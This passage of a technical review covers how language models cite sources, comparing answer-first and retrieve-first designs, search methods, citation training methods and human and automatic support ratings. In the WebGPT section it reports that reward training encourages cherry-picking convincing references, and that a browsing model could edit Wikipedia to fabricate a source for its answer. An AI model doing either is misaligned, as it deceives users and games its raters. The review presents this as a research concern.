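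The last column comes from a test of how much a better choice of paragraph could add. AutoAIS scored each of the 50 retrieved paragraphs, and the system cited the one with the highest score. PaLM's answers stayed the same, so the post-hoc system gained its 3.4 points by citing better paragraphs. The gain for retrieve-then-read is harder to interpret because its answers seem to have changed too. They matched the stored reference answers in 53.3 percent of cases instead of 41.1 percent, and a version that reads all 50 paragraphs also matched them in 53.3 percent. That version scored 63.3 for attribution, so the better choice of paragraph probably added about 8 points. AutoAIS is less reliable on single answers than on whole systems, so a perfect scoring method might add more.

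### Dense search, and citing the wrong paragraph

Bohnet and colleagues also varied the search method, the number of paragraphs the reader used, and the rule for choosing which paragraph to cite. All the readers in this table were trained with 50 paragraphs per question. The figures are human ratings, and a dash means there is no rating.

| Search | Reads 1, cites it | Reads 50, cites the top one | Reads 50, cites the top one that contains the answer |
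|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 26.0 | – | 48.5 |
| GTR, not tuned on Natural Questions | 53.8 | – | 60.0 |
| GTR, tuned | 65.5 | 51.0 | 63.3 |

They put the advantage of dense search at 17 points, the difference between the best system with GTR (65.5) and the best with BM25 (48.5). But those two systems also read and cite differently. The gap is 14.8 points when both read 50 paragraphs and cite one that contains the answer, and 39.5 when both read only the top paragraph. BM25 often ranks the wrong paragraph first, but its top 50 frequently include a useful one. Most of the benefit of dense search doesn't depend on labelled questions, since GTR reaches 60.0 without tuning on the dataset.

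The search method matters less for systems that answer first than for retrieve-then-read systems, probably because the query already contains the answer, which gives a word-matching method like BM25 words to match. The best answer-first system with BM25 scored 49.1, and the best with GTR scored 55.6. Retrieve-then-read scored about the same with BM25, at 48.5, and was ahead only with a good dense retriever.

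The middle column of the table shows the effect of careless citation. A reader with 50 paragraphs can take its answer from any of them. If it finds the answer in the seventh and the system cites the first, the citation may be useless even though the answer is right and a good source was available. That mistake lowered the score by 12.3 points (51.0 against 63.3). Requiring the cited paragraph to contain the answer recovers most of those points. The test is crude, because a paragraph can contain "1943" for an unrelated reason, but with it a reader of 50 paragraphs does almost as well as one that reads and cites a single paragraph.

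### Why an answer from memory is hard to support

A model that reads a paragraph before answering can give whatever answer the paragraph supports. PaLM answers before the search begins, so if its answer is wrong, Wikipedia may contain no supporting paragraph for even a perfect search to find.

That raises an objection to Bohnet and colleagues' conclusion. The post-hoc system may have scored lower because PaLM made mistakes rather than because support was hard to find. The designs also differ in more than order, since the reader had trained on Natural Questions and PaLM had only seen examples. But one of their comparisons suggests that the search is part of the problem. When PaLM's 64 examples were similar to the question instead of random, its answers matched the reference answers ten points more often, but attribution rose by only 0.5 points with BM25 and 3.7 with GTR. If wrong answers had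 been the main obstacle, attribution should have risen more. However, some of the ten-point gain may come from answers that follow the dataset's wording more closely.

A later dataset, *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025), provides a cleaner test, though it was not built for this purpose. Chen, Ma and colleagues started from 1,266 very hard questions that came with short answers but no sources. They gave OpenAI's o3 each question with its answer and asked it to find web pages supporting every part. For 124 questions, o3 returned nothing usable. Another 137 were excluded because at least one page could not be downloaded, sometimes because o3 had invented the address. Human annotators, who could add pages of their own, then checked the remaining 1,005, and 830 were kept. Knowing the answer clearly did not make the support easy to find, although some questions were excluded for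 other reasons and these questions are far harder than ordinary Google searches.

Even hard questions, by contrast, are easy to answer from good documents. When Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 all the evidence documents, it answered 93.5 percent of the questions correctly. It answered 35.4 percent correctly when it had to search for itself with a dense retriever, and 14.6 percent with BM25.

### One model for both jobs

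Pipelines of this kind need separate models for searching and answering. Jain, Baldini Soares and Kwiatkowski (2023), in *1-PAGER*, built a system in which one model does both while writing a single line of text. For a question about the number of episodes in season 14 of *Grey's Anatomy*, the model writes three strings: "Grey's Anatomy (season 14)", "season consists of 24 episodes" and "24". Each string narrows the collection to the passages that contain it, and the last string is the answer. If D is the whole collection and k₁, …, kₜ are the strings so far, the remaining passages are

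Dₜ = { d in D : d contains every one of k₁, …, kₜ }

While the model writes, a program allows only tokens that continue a string found in at least one of the remaining passages. It finds these tokens in an FM-index, a compressed index of the collection. The answer therefore always occurs in at least one passage that also contains the other strings, but that passage may not support the answer.

Jain and colleagues turned 55,000 queries from Natural Questions into 310,000 such paths for training. Most of the paths begin with the title of the right page. They compared the resulting system with systems that find and read one 100-word Wikipedia passage. All the answering models in this table derive from the same version of T5, a Google language model. DPR is a widely used dense retriever.

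| System | Correct passage ranked first (%) | Answer matches reference (%) |
|---|---|---|
| T5 from memory | – | 26.8 |
| BM25, then reader | 23.6 | 17.9 |
| DPR, then reader | 46.5 | 35.6 |
| 1-PAGER | 46.3 | 31.7 |
| 1-PAGER's passage, then reader | 46.3 | 34.2 |

1-PAGER finds passages as well as DPR but answers less accurately, because it never reads the passage and has only its own strings and the list of permitted tokens. When asked who decides the number of judges in the high court, it found the right passage but answered "Chief Justice of India" instead of "President of India". Adding a separate model to read the passage closes more than half of the gap in accuracy. Writing the strings before the answer helps even without the index to block tokens, raising T5's score from 26.8 to 29.3 percent.

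On two datasets that neither system had trained on, 1-PAGER was better than DPR at finding passages, scoring 38.0 percent to DPR's 32.0 on one and 63.8 to 51.6 on the other. But the method is sensitive to punctuation. Its index treats "(I" and "I" as different tokens, so when a page was titled "Sorry (I Ran All the Way Home)", the model could not start with "I Ran All the Way Home". Adding the surrounding punctuation to some of the training answers raised accuracy from 26.4 to 28.7 percent. The 31.7 percent in the table is for the same model when it keeps five candidate paths as it writes instead of one. Jain and colleagues didn't ask raters whether the passages support the answers, so their results aren't directly comparable with the human ratings from 2022.

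A more ambitious approach, in which the model remembers its sources, has made less progress. In *Cite Pretrain*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4.1 to answer questions and name the source documents from memory. On questions based on Wikipedia, 23.0 percent of its citations supported their claims. On questions about scientific papers, its answers scored 93 out of 100 for accuracy, but none of its citations named the right paper. It also scored zero on a set of web pages, but this was not a fair test, because a language model had made up names for pages without good titles, and GPT-4.1 could not have known those names.

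Huang and colleagues then trained a much smaller model, Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion parameters, to remember where facts came from. Adding each document's title to the end of its text did little, and citation precision on the scientific questions was 2.4 percent. So they generated two more kinds of training material. In one, a question names a document and the model has to recall facts from it. In the other, the model answers a question that draws on several documents and names them. This added about seven times as much text as the original documents contained. Precision rose to 32.6 percent on the scientific questions and was between 24 and 33 percent across the four test sets.

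The trained model did more than guess plausible titles. On one test set of 6,822 documents, the correct title ranked 208th on average in similarity to the question and answer, and the model was still right about 40 percent of the time when the title gave little help. The model was better at remembering documents than at citing them. It named the correct document in 95 percent of cases when given the full text, and in 54 percent when given a question with its own answer.

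Citing from memory is useful in practice because a system that searches has to read far more text, which Huang and colleagues estimate at about 130 times as much per question. In their tests, citing from memory worked better than citing retrieved documents when the search was poor, but worse when it was good. Systems that combined the two methods generally did best.

### Does searching first still win?

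The ten-point lead of 2022 largely disappears when the answering model has already read the source. Buchmann, Liu and Gurevych (2024), in *Attribute or Abstain*, compared the designs on single long documents. In their answer-first design, the model reads the document and answers, and a retriever then looks for supporting paragraphs in the same document. In the search-first design, the model sees only the retrieved paragraphs. A third option is to read the document and cite paragraphs in the same step as answering. These are the shares of supported answers on Natural Questions, as judged by an entailment model:

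| Model | Answer, then search (%) | Search, then answer (%) | Answer and cite together (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 42 | 36 | 49 |
| GPT-3.5 | 44 | 42 | 38 |
| Flan-T5, fine-tuned | 61 | 62 | 75 |
| Mistral 7B | 42 | 42 | 15 |
| Longchat 7B | 33 | 32 | 2 |

Searching first gave none of the five models a real advantage. GPT-4 answered at most 100 questions, so its figures are rough. The small models without fine-tuning were bad at citing sources in the same step as answering, but the fine-tuned Flan-T5 did much better with that method than with any other.

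Buchmann and colleagues found that, on questions about research papers, searching first gave GPT-4 better-supported answers (83 percent against 68) but worse ones overall (a score of 56 against 65). The trade-off was the same in 2022, when the retrieve-then-read system had the most attributable answers but another system had more that matched the references. A model that sees only two paragraphs tends to say what those paragraphs support, whether or not they answer the question well.

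Searching for sources after answering looks even better in *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues, 2026), but not on every set of questions. On ASQA, a set of questions answered from Wikipedia, a system that answered first and then searched for sources scored 93.7 out of 100 for citing the right documents. The best score for a model instructed to write its own citations was 33.9. However, the answer-first system had fewer than two documents per question to choose from on average, which made the right ones easy to pick. On biomedical questions, with five documents each, it scored 47.4 and the instructed model scored 58.1. The answer-first system scored lower for finding the exact supporting passage, with 75.1 on ASQA and only 16.8 on the biomedical questions. The models tested had 8 and 12 billion parameters, and larger ones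 may cite much better when asked.

The comparison by Saxena and colleagues is harder to reconcile with the 2022 result, because citing afterwards included about twice as many of the reference sources on ALCE. The measure may explain part of the difference. A system can include more of the reference sources by citing more, but that is a different goal from finding one paragraph that fully supports one answer. The advantage also varied a lot by task. On scientific citations the two approaches were nearly equal, with 26 percent correctness for citing afterwards and 27 percent for citing while writing.

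Some newer systems combine the two orders. *MegaMem* (2026) describes one that retrieves a limited set of documents, answers only from those, and then checks which of them support the answer. This avoids the main weakness of post-hoc attribution, because the answer comes from documents the system has already retrieved. The final check can remove a source but can't add one or change the answer. It cut the average number of listed sources from 5.00 to 2.31.

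None of these experiments repeats the 2022 test by having a current model answer from memory and then search all of Wikipedia for one supporting paragraph. The order of answering and searching seems to matter less than whether the model had a source when it answered. It is still hard to find a source that supports an answer given from memory, but once the model has read suitable documents, adding the citation afterwards can work as well as searching first, or better.

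### Is dense search still necessary?

The other finding from 2022, the advantage of dense search, has changed more. At first it seemed to hold for research agents, language models that search repeatedly and decide what to look for next. On the 830 questions of BrowseComp-Plus, GPT-5 answered 55.9 percent correctly with BM25 and 70.1 percent with a dense retriever. The share of its citations that pointed to relevant evidence also rose, from 71.8 to 83.4 percent.

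*Rethinking Agentic Search with Pi-Serini* (Hsu, Yang and Lin, 2026) showed that much of this gap came from badly chosen BM25 settings. One setting controls how much repeats of a word add to a document's score, and another controls the correction for document length. The usual values suit short passages, but these documents average more than 5,000 words. In a test with GPT-5.4 on 100 questions, changing only these values raised accuracy from 64 to 82 percent. The full system also retrieves up to 1,000 documents per search instead of five, and the agent can page through the list and open what looks useful. With all these changes, GPT-5 reached 74.6 percent using BM25, slightly above the 73.0 percent that the earlier dense system scored under the same judge. GPT-5.5 reached 83.1 percent.

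Hsu and colleagues haven't shown that BM25 is the better method, because they didn't give a dense retriever the same long lists and tools. *SAGE* (2026) reports that BM25 consistently beat dense retrievers for research agents on its own test. It attributes the difference from the BrowseComp-Plus results partly to the queries, since its agents searched with keywords and those in BrowseComp-Plus wrote natural-language questions. That would also help explain the 2022 result, when each system had one search and BM25 had to rely on the user's wording, whereas an agent can try other words.

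With GPT-5.5, the searches returned 94.7 percent of the evidence documents, but the agent opened or cited only 58.9 percent of them. For this system, recognizing the right source in a long list of results is now a bigger problem than retrieving it.

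## How are models taught to cite while they write?

A short answer usually needs one source, which a program can attach. A longer answer may draw on a different page for each sentence, so researchers have tried to make the model place the citations itself. The main obstacle is a lack of training material, because people rarely write answers in which every sentence points to the passage that supports it, and paying them to do so is expensive. OpenAI paid for such answers in 2021, and later researchers have mostly looked for cheaper substitutes.

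### WebGPT and the persuasive quotation

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) taught GPT-3 to answer questions with a text-only web browser. At each step the model receives a written summary of the question, the visible part of the page and a few other details. It replies with a command to search Bing, follow a link, scroll, find a phrase or quote a passage. A program carries out the command and updates the summary, which is the model's only memory of its earlier steps. The quote command saves the passage with the page's title and domain. When the browsing ends, the model receives the question and the saved quotations and writes an answer that cites the quotations by number.

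Contractors used the same browser to answer about 6,000 questions, mostly from ELI5, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. Raters then compared about 21,500 pairs of answers to the same question, each with its quotations. They could record judgements on several qualities, but only the overall verdict (better, worse or equal) went into training. From these verdicts a second model, called a reward model, learned to give each answer a score r such that

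probability that raters prefer answer A to answer B = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

If answer A scores one point higher than another answer, raters should prefer A about 73 percent of the time. The best version of WebGPT writes 64 answers to each question and returns the one with the highest score.

Raters preferred this version's answers to the contractors' own in 56 percent of comparisons, counting ties as half. Imitation alone should not raise that figure above 50 percent, so the reward model probably accounts for the excess. The figure was 69 percent against the highest-voted Reddit answers, after Nakano and colleagues removed the citations to make the two kinds of answer look more alike.

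Nakano and colleagues saw a flaw in their reward. Raters judge an answer by the quotations that come with it, so training encourages models to "cherry-pick references that they expect labelers to find convincing", even when those references misrepresent the evidence as a whole. WebGPT showed early signs of this, usually accepting whatever a question assumed. The researchers expected the problem to get worse with more capable models and more subjective questions, and suggested debate, in which models look for evidence both for and against a claim. WebGPT could only search and follow links, but they pointed out that a model able to fill in web forms could edit Wikipedia to create a source for its answer, and that reinforcement learning would probably strengthen this behavior if the model happened to try it.

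### GopherCite's single quotation

GopherCite does less searching than WebGPT and more reading. It passes the user's question to Google unchanged, reads long stretches of the resulting pages, and writes an answer, a page title and one quotation as a single string. While it writes the quotation, a program can block any token that departs from the page, which guarantees that the quotation is verbatim. The answer comes first in the string:

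P(answer, quotation | question, pages) = P(answer | question, pages) × P(quotation | answer, question, pages)

The model writes its answer first and then picks a quotation to fit it, although it has access to the pages during both steps.

Menick and colleagues avoided the cost of human demonstrations by fine-tuning Gopher, DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter model, on its own answers. They prompted it for tens of thousands of answers with quotations, had raters judge them, and kept about 5,000 good ones. They then trained a reward model on some 33,000 rated pairs to predict which answer raters preferred and whether each answer was both plausible and supported, whereas in WebGPT support counted only through the overall preference. Like the raters, the reward model was given only the quotation and not the rest of the page, so it couldn't detect a quotation that left out an important qualification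 in the next paragraph.

On Natural Questions, raters found 80 percent of GopherCite's answers plausible and supported when it generated 64 candidates and returned the one with the highest reward score. The figure was 50 percent with a single candidate and 83.5 percent for the dataset's own answers and paragraphs. On ELI5, the best version reached 67 percent. The reward score can also be used to select which questions to answer. When the system answers only the 70 percent of questions on which its answers score highest, the success rate rises to over 90 percent on Natural Questions and over 80 percent on ELI5. In both projects, picking the best of many answers improved results more than reinforcement learning did.

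Bohnet and colleagues objected to the 80 percent figure because it rests on only 115 of 307 questions. Menick and colleagues kept a question only if every system in the comparison had a rated answer to it, which is fair to the systems because they all face the same questions. But if raters tended to skip confusing items, the remaining questions are easier than the full set, and the absolute figure is too high. Even without that problem, a sample this small leaves a margin of error of about six points either way.

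### Asking for citations in the prompt

By 2023 models could follow instructions well enough to cite without special training. *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) introduced the ALCE benchmark to measure how well they did it. The basic prompt contains an instruction, two worked examples, the question and five numbered passages of 100 words each. The model must write an answer with the numbers of the supporting passages in brackets after each sentence.

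Five passages often don't contain everything the answer needs. For ASQA, the part of ALCE made up of ambiguous questions, the top five contained only 56.8 percent of the reference answers. The other prompts try to get around this limit or to improve the citations:

- Summaries or extracts replace the full passages, so that ten fit into the prompt.
- The model can ask to see the full text behind a summary.
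- The model searches while it writes, seeing one passage at a time.
- The model writes four answers, and a program keeps the one with the best automatic citation score.
- The model answers from memory, and a program then cites the closest of 100 retrieved passages for each sentence.

These are the results for ChatGPT on ASQA. Correctness is the share of reference answers that appear in the text. Citation recall is the share of sentences whose cited passages fully support them, and citation precision is the share of citations that contribute to that support. An entailment model scores both citation measures.

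| Method | Correctness | Citation recall | Citation precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five full passages | 40.4 | 73.6 | 72.5 |
| Best of four answers | 40.2 | 84.8 | 81.6 |
| Ten summaries | 43.3 | 68.9 | 61.8 |
| Ten summaries, full text on request | 39.1 | 73.4 | 66.5 |
| Ten extracts | 41.4 | 65.3 | 57.4 |
| Search while writing | 32.4 | 58.3 | 58.2 |
| Answer from memory, then cite | 38.3 | 26.7 | 26.7 |

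The simplest prompt is hard to improve on. Summaries let the model find more answers, but they leave out details needed for the citations. Searching while writing did worse on all three measures, because the model had trouble writing detailed search queries before it had seen any passages.

Choosing the best of four answers improved recall, but the program that picked the answers also scored them, which can inflate the measured gain. Gao, Yen and colleagues had people check a sample. On ASQA, the automatic recall score rose from 75.3 to 83.9, while the human score rose only from 74.7 to 79.3, so about half of the gain was real. On ELI5, the automatic score rose by 10.2 points and the human score by 8.9, so most of the gain was real.

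The choice of model mattered more than the prompt. LLaMA with 13 billion parameters had a citation recall of 10.6 on ASQA. It could copy facts from the passages but cited them wrongly or not at all. Vicuna, the same model after training on instructions, scored 51.1. All these models date from 2023, and even the best left about half of its sentences on ELI5 without full support.

### Planning with questions first

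Prompting a model for citations doesn't organize its writing around the sources. Fierro, Amplayo and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Plan and Generate Text with Citations*, trained a model to write a list of questions before its answer, roughly one for each sentence of the answer. In one version, the model makes up the questions. In the other, a separate program first writes questions that each retrieved passage could answer, and the model copies some of them into its plan. Each copied question comes from a known passage, so the plan already links each sentence to a source.

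To get training data, Fierro and colleagues took existing answers and had an entailment model label each sentence with the passage that best supported it. They generated many candidate questions and kept the ones that shared the most words with each sentence. They then fine-tuned a model with 3 billion parameters to write the plan and the cited answer in one go.

| Version | Automatic support score | Sentences fully supported, human raters (%) |
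|---|---|---|
| No plan | 72.6 | 46.9 |
| Made-up questions | 74.2 | 49.4 |
| Copied questions | 74.4 | 58.3 |

The automatic judge scored the two kinds of plan almost the same, but human raters scored copied questions clearly higher. They rated only 50 answers per system, though the difference was statistically significant. The plan works best as preparation for an answer that contains the citations. When the model put its citations after the questions instead, the automatic score for made-up questions fell from 74 to 61.

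Fierro and colleagues also tested the version with made-up questions on ALCE, without training it on ALCE's datasets. Raters found full support for 88 percent of its cited sentences, compared with 77 percent for ChatGPT with the basic prompt. But its answers were less complete, covering 5.2 percent of the reference claims on ELI5, compared with 12.0 percent for ChatGPT. A model can get a high citation score by writing safe sentences that stay close to a passage, and this one may have done so.

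### Selecting the evidence before writing

*Attribute First, then Generate* reverses GopherCite's order. Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute First, then Generate*, have the model choose the evidence and then write only what the evidence contains:

1. The model copies out the spans of the source documents that bear on the question. A program finds each span in its document by matching the text and drops any that it can't find.
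2. The model groups the spans into clusters and puts the clusters in order. Each cluster is the material for one sentence.
3. The model writes the sentences one at a time. Sentence i + 1 comes from p(s_{i+1} | s_1, …, s_i, C_{i+1}), where C_{i+1} is its cluster of spans and s_1 to s_i are the sentences so far.

The cluster then serves as the citation, so nobody has to search for support, and the reader can check a few phrases instead of a whole document. The model needs the earlier sentences to keep the text coherent. Slobodkin and colleagues compared 113 sentences with versions written without that context, and about 30 percent of the originals connected better to the rest of the text.

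The version tested with human raters uses Google's Gemini to plan and write in one step. It was compared with Gemini citing whole documents after each sentence, as in ALCE.

| Task | Method | Supported sentences (%) | Seconds to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions | Cite whole documents | 87.6 | 59 |
| | Select first | 94.4 | 35 |
| Summarizing several documents | Cite whole documents | 89.3 | 47 |
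| | Select first | 79.9 | 22 |

For questions, selecting first gives better support and cuts the checking time by about 40 percent. The real advantage may be larger, because Gemini left 27 percent of its sentences without a citation in the automatic evaluation, and the human score of 87.6 seems not to count these. For summaries, selecting first halves the time, but support falls by 9 points, partly because a whole document is more likely than a few phrases to contain everything in a sentence. The model also sees the text around the chosen spans while it writes, and some of that text ends up in the output. Slobodkin and colleagues found that 42 percent of the unsupported sentences were partly supported, with the missing details mostly in the same sentence as the chosen span or the next one, so a reader can usually find them just outside the highlighted words. The method takes more computing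 time than writing an answer directly, since each stage needs its own call to the model.

Models can be trained to select quotations before they write. Huang, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Fine-Grained Grounded Citations for Attributed Large Language Models*, fine-tuned Llama 2 on about 8,000 answers by ChatGPT, each with a list of supporting quotations before the text. The resulting system, FRONT, sometimes wrote answers that didn't match its own quotations, so they added a round of preference training. The model saw the same quotations followed by a good answer and by a careless one from a weaker model, and learned to favour the good one. FRONT improved citation quality on ALCE by an average of 14 percent over the baselines and surpassed ChatGPT.

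### Separate rewards for answers and citations

The reward models of WebGPT and GopherCite give each answer one overall score, and the score doesn't identify which sentence or citation was at fault. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards*, replaced it with three rewards that a program can compute:

- Correctness: +0.2 for each reference answer that appears in the text, and −0.2 for each one that is missing.
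- Citation recall: +0.2 for each sentence that its cited passages together entail, and −0.2 for each other sentence.
- Citation precision: +0.2 for each useful citation and −0.2 for each useless one. A citation is useful if its sentence has full support and the passage either entails the sentence alone or is needed to complete the support.

One of ALCE's questions is when the United States broke away from England. In an invented example, the reference answers are 2 July 1776 and 3 September 1783. The model writes "The United States declared independence on 2 July 1776" and cites passages 1 and 2. It then writes "The Treaty of Paris followed on 3 September 1783" and cites passage 3. Passage 1 gives the date of the declaration, passage 2 is about decolonization in general, and passage 3 describes the treaty without dating it.

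| What the program checks | Finding | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 2 July 1776 | in the text | +0.2 |
| 3 September 1783 | in the text | +0.2 |
| First sentence | passages 1 and 2 entail it | +0.2 |
| Second sentence | passage 3 lacks the date | −0.2 |
| Citation of passage 1 | enough alone | +0.2 |
| Citation of passage 2 | adds nothing | −0.2 |
| Citation of passage 3 | sentence lacks support | −0.2 |
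| Total | | +0.2 |

Replacing passage 3 with a passage that dates the treaty would raise the total to 1.0, and also dropping passage 2 would raise it to 1.2. If the model left out the second sentence, it would lose 0.4 for correctness and gain 0.4 by avoiding the two penalties, so the total would stay at 0.2. With these weights, including a true statement with one bad citation scores the same as omitting it, while including one with two bad citations scores lower, so the model does better to leave that statement out.

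Huang, Hu and colleagues started with a Llama 2 model of 7 billion parameters that had learned to imitate ChatGPT's cited answers. The model then wrote new answers sentence by sentence. At each step a program kept the eight partial answers with the highest total reward, and the model trained on the answers selected this way. In a final round of reinforcement learning, the program rewarded each citation at its closing bracket, each sentence at its last token, and correctness at the end of the text. For comparison, the researchers trained another model on the sum of the same three rewards, given as one score for the whole answer.

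| Model | ASQA: correctness | Citation recall | Citation precision | ELI5: correctness | Citation recall | Citation precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, prompted | 40.0 | 74.7 | 71.0 | 13.5 | 50.9 | 47.6 |
| Llama 2, imitating ChatGPT | 35.6 | 74.8 | 68.0 | 12.0 | 49.7 | 45.7 |
| One combined reward | 37.3 | 74.9 | 69.4 | 11.2 | 55.6 | 50.6 |
| Separate rewards | 40.1 | 77.8 | 76.3 | 11.5 | 60.9 | 60.2 |

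The separate rewards gave the best citations on both datasets, and the small model outperformed ChatGPT. The gains were mostly in citations, and correctness on ELI5 fell slightly. On ALCE's third dataset, where each answer is a list of names, citation recall and precision rose by only about one point.

Each reward is needed. In a test without the citation rewards, the model wrote longer answers to include more of the reference answers, and citation recall on ASQA fell from 77.7 to 49.5. Without the correctness reward, citations improved slightly, but the model gave fewer of the right answers.

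The improvement in citations is probably somewhat smaller than these figures indicate, because the entailment model that scored the final answers was also used to pick the answers for the first round of training. ALCE's human check showed how much this can inflate a score. Huang, Hu and colleagues examined 30 answers themselves and found that nearly two thirds of the citation errors came from misreading the passages, as when the model mistook *Kiske*, a solo album by the singer Michael Kiske, for one of his bands. About a third were irrelevant citations, sometimes attached to statements from the model's own memory.

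### Synthetic examples and self-supervision

Researchers have also trained models on artificial data. *Towards Improved Multi-Source Attribution for Long-Form Answer Generation* (Patel, Subramanian and colleagues, 2024) used a Llama 2 model to expand short answers from an existing dataset into cited paragraphs, to create examples in which an answer needs several sources. Training on these examples first, and then on the target dataset, worked better than training on the target dataset alone. But such examples can also teach a model to attach citations to errors. In one of the paper's illustrations, the source dates Jonathan Stark's French Open doubles title to 1994, while the generated paragraph gives 1995 and cites that source.

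SynQA reduces this risk by starting from the evidence. In *On Synthesizing Data for Context Attribution in Question Answering*, Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2025) pick sentences from linked Wikipedia articles and have a large model write a question and answer that those sentences support, so the correct citations are known from the start. They then add similar articles as distractors. Small models trained on about a million such examples were better at finding the supporting sentences than much larger models without this training on all but one dataset in the comparison. The small models find these sentences after another model has written the answer, but the same kind of data could in principle train a model to cite as it writes.

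SelfCite, which Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues introduced in 2025, needs neither human labels nor an entailment model for its reward. It uses the model's own probabilities. Let C be all the text the model has in front of it, E the sentences it cites, and s the statement it has written. The reward is

log p(s | E) − log p(s | C without E)

The score is high when the cited sentences alone make the statement likely and removing them makes the statement unlikely. The method can use this score to choose the best of several candidate citations or to create preference pairs for training. It raised the combined score for citation recall and precision by up to 5.3 points on LongBench-Cite, a benchmark of questions about long documents.

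This reward doesn't depend on what a rater finds convincing, which avoids one of the problems with WebGPT. But if the model learned a fact in training, it will assign the statement a high probability with or without the passage, so the reward will barely differ between a good citation and a bad one.

### During or after?

Patel and colleagues argue that developers can improve a separate citation step without changing the answers. They add that when a model cites while it writes, the sources can shape its answer, but the model is harder to train, and developers have to retrain it whenever they change the citation style.

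Experiments comparing citing while writing with citing afterwards seem to contradict each other. In ALCE, citing afterwards lowered citation recall on ASQA by 47 points. FRONT reported a similar gap with other models. A version of Mistral scored 62.5 for citation quality when it cited while writing and 24.5 when a program added the citations later. But when Saxena and colleagues compared the two methods on ALCE, citing afterwards did better.

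The experiments differ in how the model answered and in what was measured. In ALCE's version of citing afterwards, the model answered from memory. Gao, Yen and colleagues found that its sentences were often correct but unlike any retrieved passage, so the program had nothing suitable to cite. ALCE's recall measures whether the cited passages support each sentence, while the coverage score of Saxena and colleagues measures how many of the reference sources are cited.

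Saxena and colleagues describe their result as a trade-off between coverage and correctness. Citing after writing finds more of the relevant sources, while citing during writing finds fewer but can be more accurate. They recommend citing afterwards for most high-stakes uses, and citing during writing where precision matters most, such as strict claim verification. This advice is reasonable, but the evidence that citing during writing is more accurate comes mainly from their puzzling result on FEVER.

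The trade-off that Buchmann and colleagues found between support and answer quality also appears in ALCE. On ELI5, ChatGPT covered 18.6 percent of the reference claims from memory but only 12.0 percent when it had five passages to cite. Gao, Yen and colleagues found that irrelevant passages easily distracted the model.

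## How is it judged whether a source supports a claim?

Nearly every result so far depends on people or programs deciding whether a passage supports a sentence. The programs cost little to run and rank systems much as people do, but they make many mistakes on single claims. People also disagree with each other about these decisions.

### Two questions for a human rater

Rashkin and colleagues split the AIS rating into two steps. The rater first sees the statement and any earlier conversation, without the source, and decides whether all of the information in the statement is interpretable. If it is, the rater then sees the source and decides whether it fully supports all of that information. Hiding the source at first matters because a rater who could see it might use it to work out who "he" is and accept a sentence that is unclear without it.

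In the second step, raters must reject a statement that changes a small detail, leaves out important context or uses misleading wording, even if the rest is right. They can also flag an item that is too garbled to judge or whose source requires expert knowledge. Flagged items don't count towards the scores, so the published figures describe material that an ordinary reader can follow.

Nine full-time annotators in Hyderabad rated the items after training that required them to justify each decision in writing. Five of them rated each item, and the majority decided. By the end, they took an average of 73 seconds to rate an answer in a conversation and 264 seconds to rate a news summary.

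As a basic check on the ratings, answers should be judged attributable more often when the model has read the source, and they were. Raters found about 87 percent of the interpretable answers attributable in that case, compared with 22 to 25 percent when a similar model had answered without the source.

Rashkin and colleagues measured agreement between annotators with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. They also compared the annotators' ratings with those of two of the researchers on 50 conversational answers and 50 summaries.

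| Material | Interpretable: among annotators | Attributable: among annotators | Interpretable: with researchers | Attributable: with researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in conversations (QReCC) | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Answers in conversations (Wizard of Wikipedia) | 0.60 | 0.79 | – | – |
| News summaries | 0.46 | 0.69 | −0.04 | 0.61 |
| Descriptions of tables | 0.84 | 0.74 | – | – |

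Any two annotators gave the same verdict on attribution about nine times out of ten. They agreed less with the researchers, who were stricter. Annotators and researchers agreed no better than chance on whether a summary was interpretable.

A stricter reading isn't always better. In one case, an answer stated that John Mayer created a charity called the Back to You Fund, and the source attributed the fund to "mayer". The annotators accepted the answer, but the researchers did not, because "mayer" might refer to someone else with that name. The same passage mentions that the foundation auctions "exclusive john mayer items", so the annotators seem to have been right.

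### AutoAIS

Five human ratings per answer are too expensive for everyday development, so researchers use an automatic measure called AutoAIS. The version that Bohnet and colleagues used is a T5 model with 11 billion parameters, trained on collections of text pairs labelled for entailment. It receives the cited passage as the premise and the statement as the hypothesis. For a short answer, the hypothesis combines the question with the answer. The model outputs the probability that the premise entails the hypothesis, and the answer counts as attributable if that probability is at least 0.5. A system's score is the share of its answers that are attributable by this test.

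The entailment model receives only these two texts and can't use the rest of the conversation as a human rater can. Someone therefore first has to replace a reply like "he was 25 years old" with its explicature, which names George Harrison and the album. Otherwise, the model may reject a supported sentence because nothing identifies "he", or accept an unsupported one because the passage mentions some other man of 25.

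Xing, Baldwin and Lau (2024) point out in *Evaluating Evidence Attribution in Generated Fact Checking Explanations* that most automatic evaluations skip the rewriting because it is expensive to do by hand and hard to automate. Their own test keeps the context. They took 100 fact-checked claims, had language models write explanations with citations, and removed all the citations to one piece of evidence. Annotators then read the whole explanation and marked the sentences that should cite that evidence. If the original citations were accurate, the annotators should have marked the sentences that originally carried them. For GPT-4's explanations, the F1 score for this overlap (1 is a perfect match) was 0.63 when people had selected the evidence and 0.74 when GPT-4 had.

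This test measures something slightly different from support, because a sentence can fit the evidence without citing it. Xing and colleagues had programs do the annotators' job and found that language models matched the annotators' judgments more closely than entailment models did.

### Good for comparing systems, poor on single answers

Bohnet and colleagues found a correlation of 0.96 (1 would mean a perfect straight-line relationship) between AutoAIS scores and human ratings across their question-answering systems. For individual questions within a single system, the correlation was much lower and varied between systems. Both can be true because opposite mistakes cancel out in a system's overall score. If AutoAIS wrongly passes 100 of 1,000 answers and wrongly fails another 100, the overall score is exactly right, although a fifth of the verdicts are wrong.

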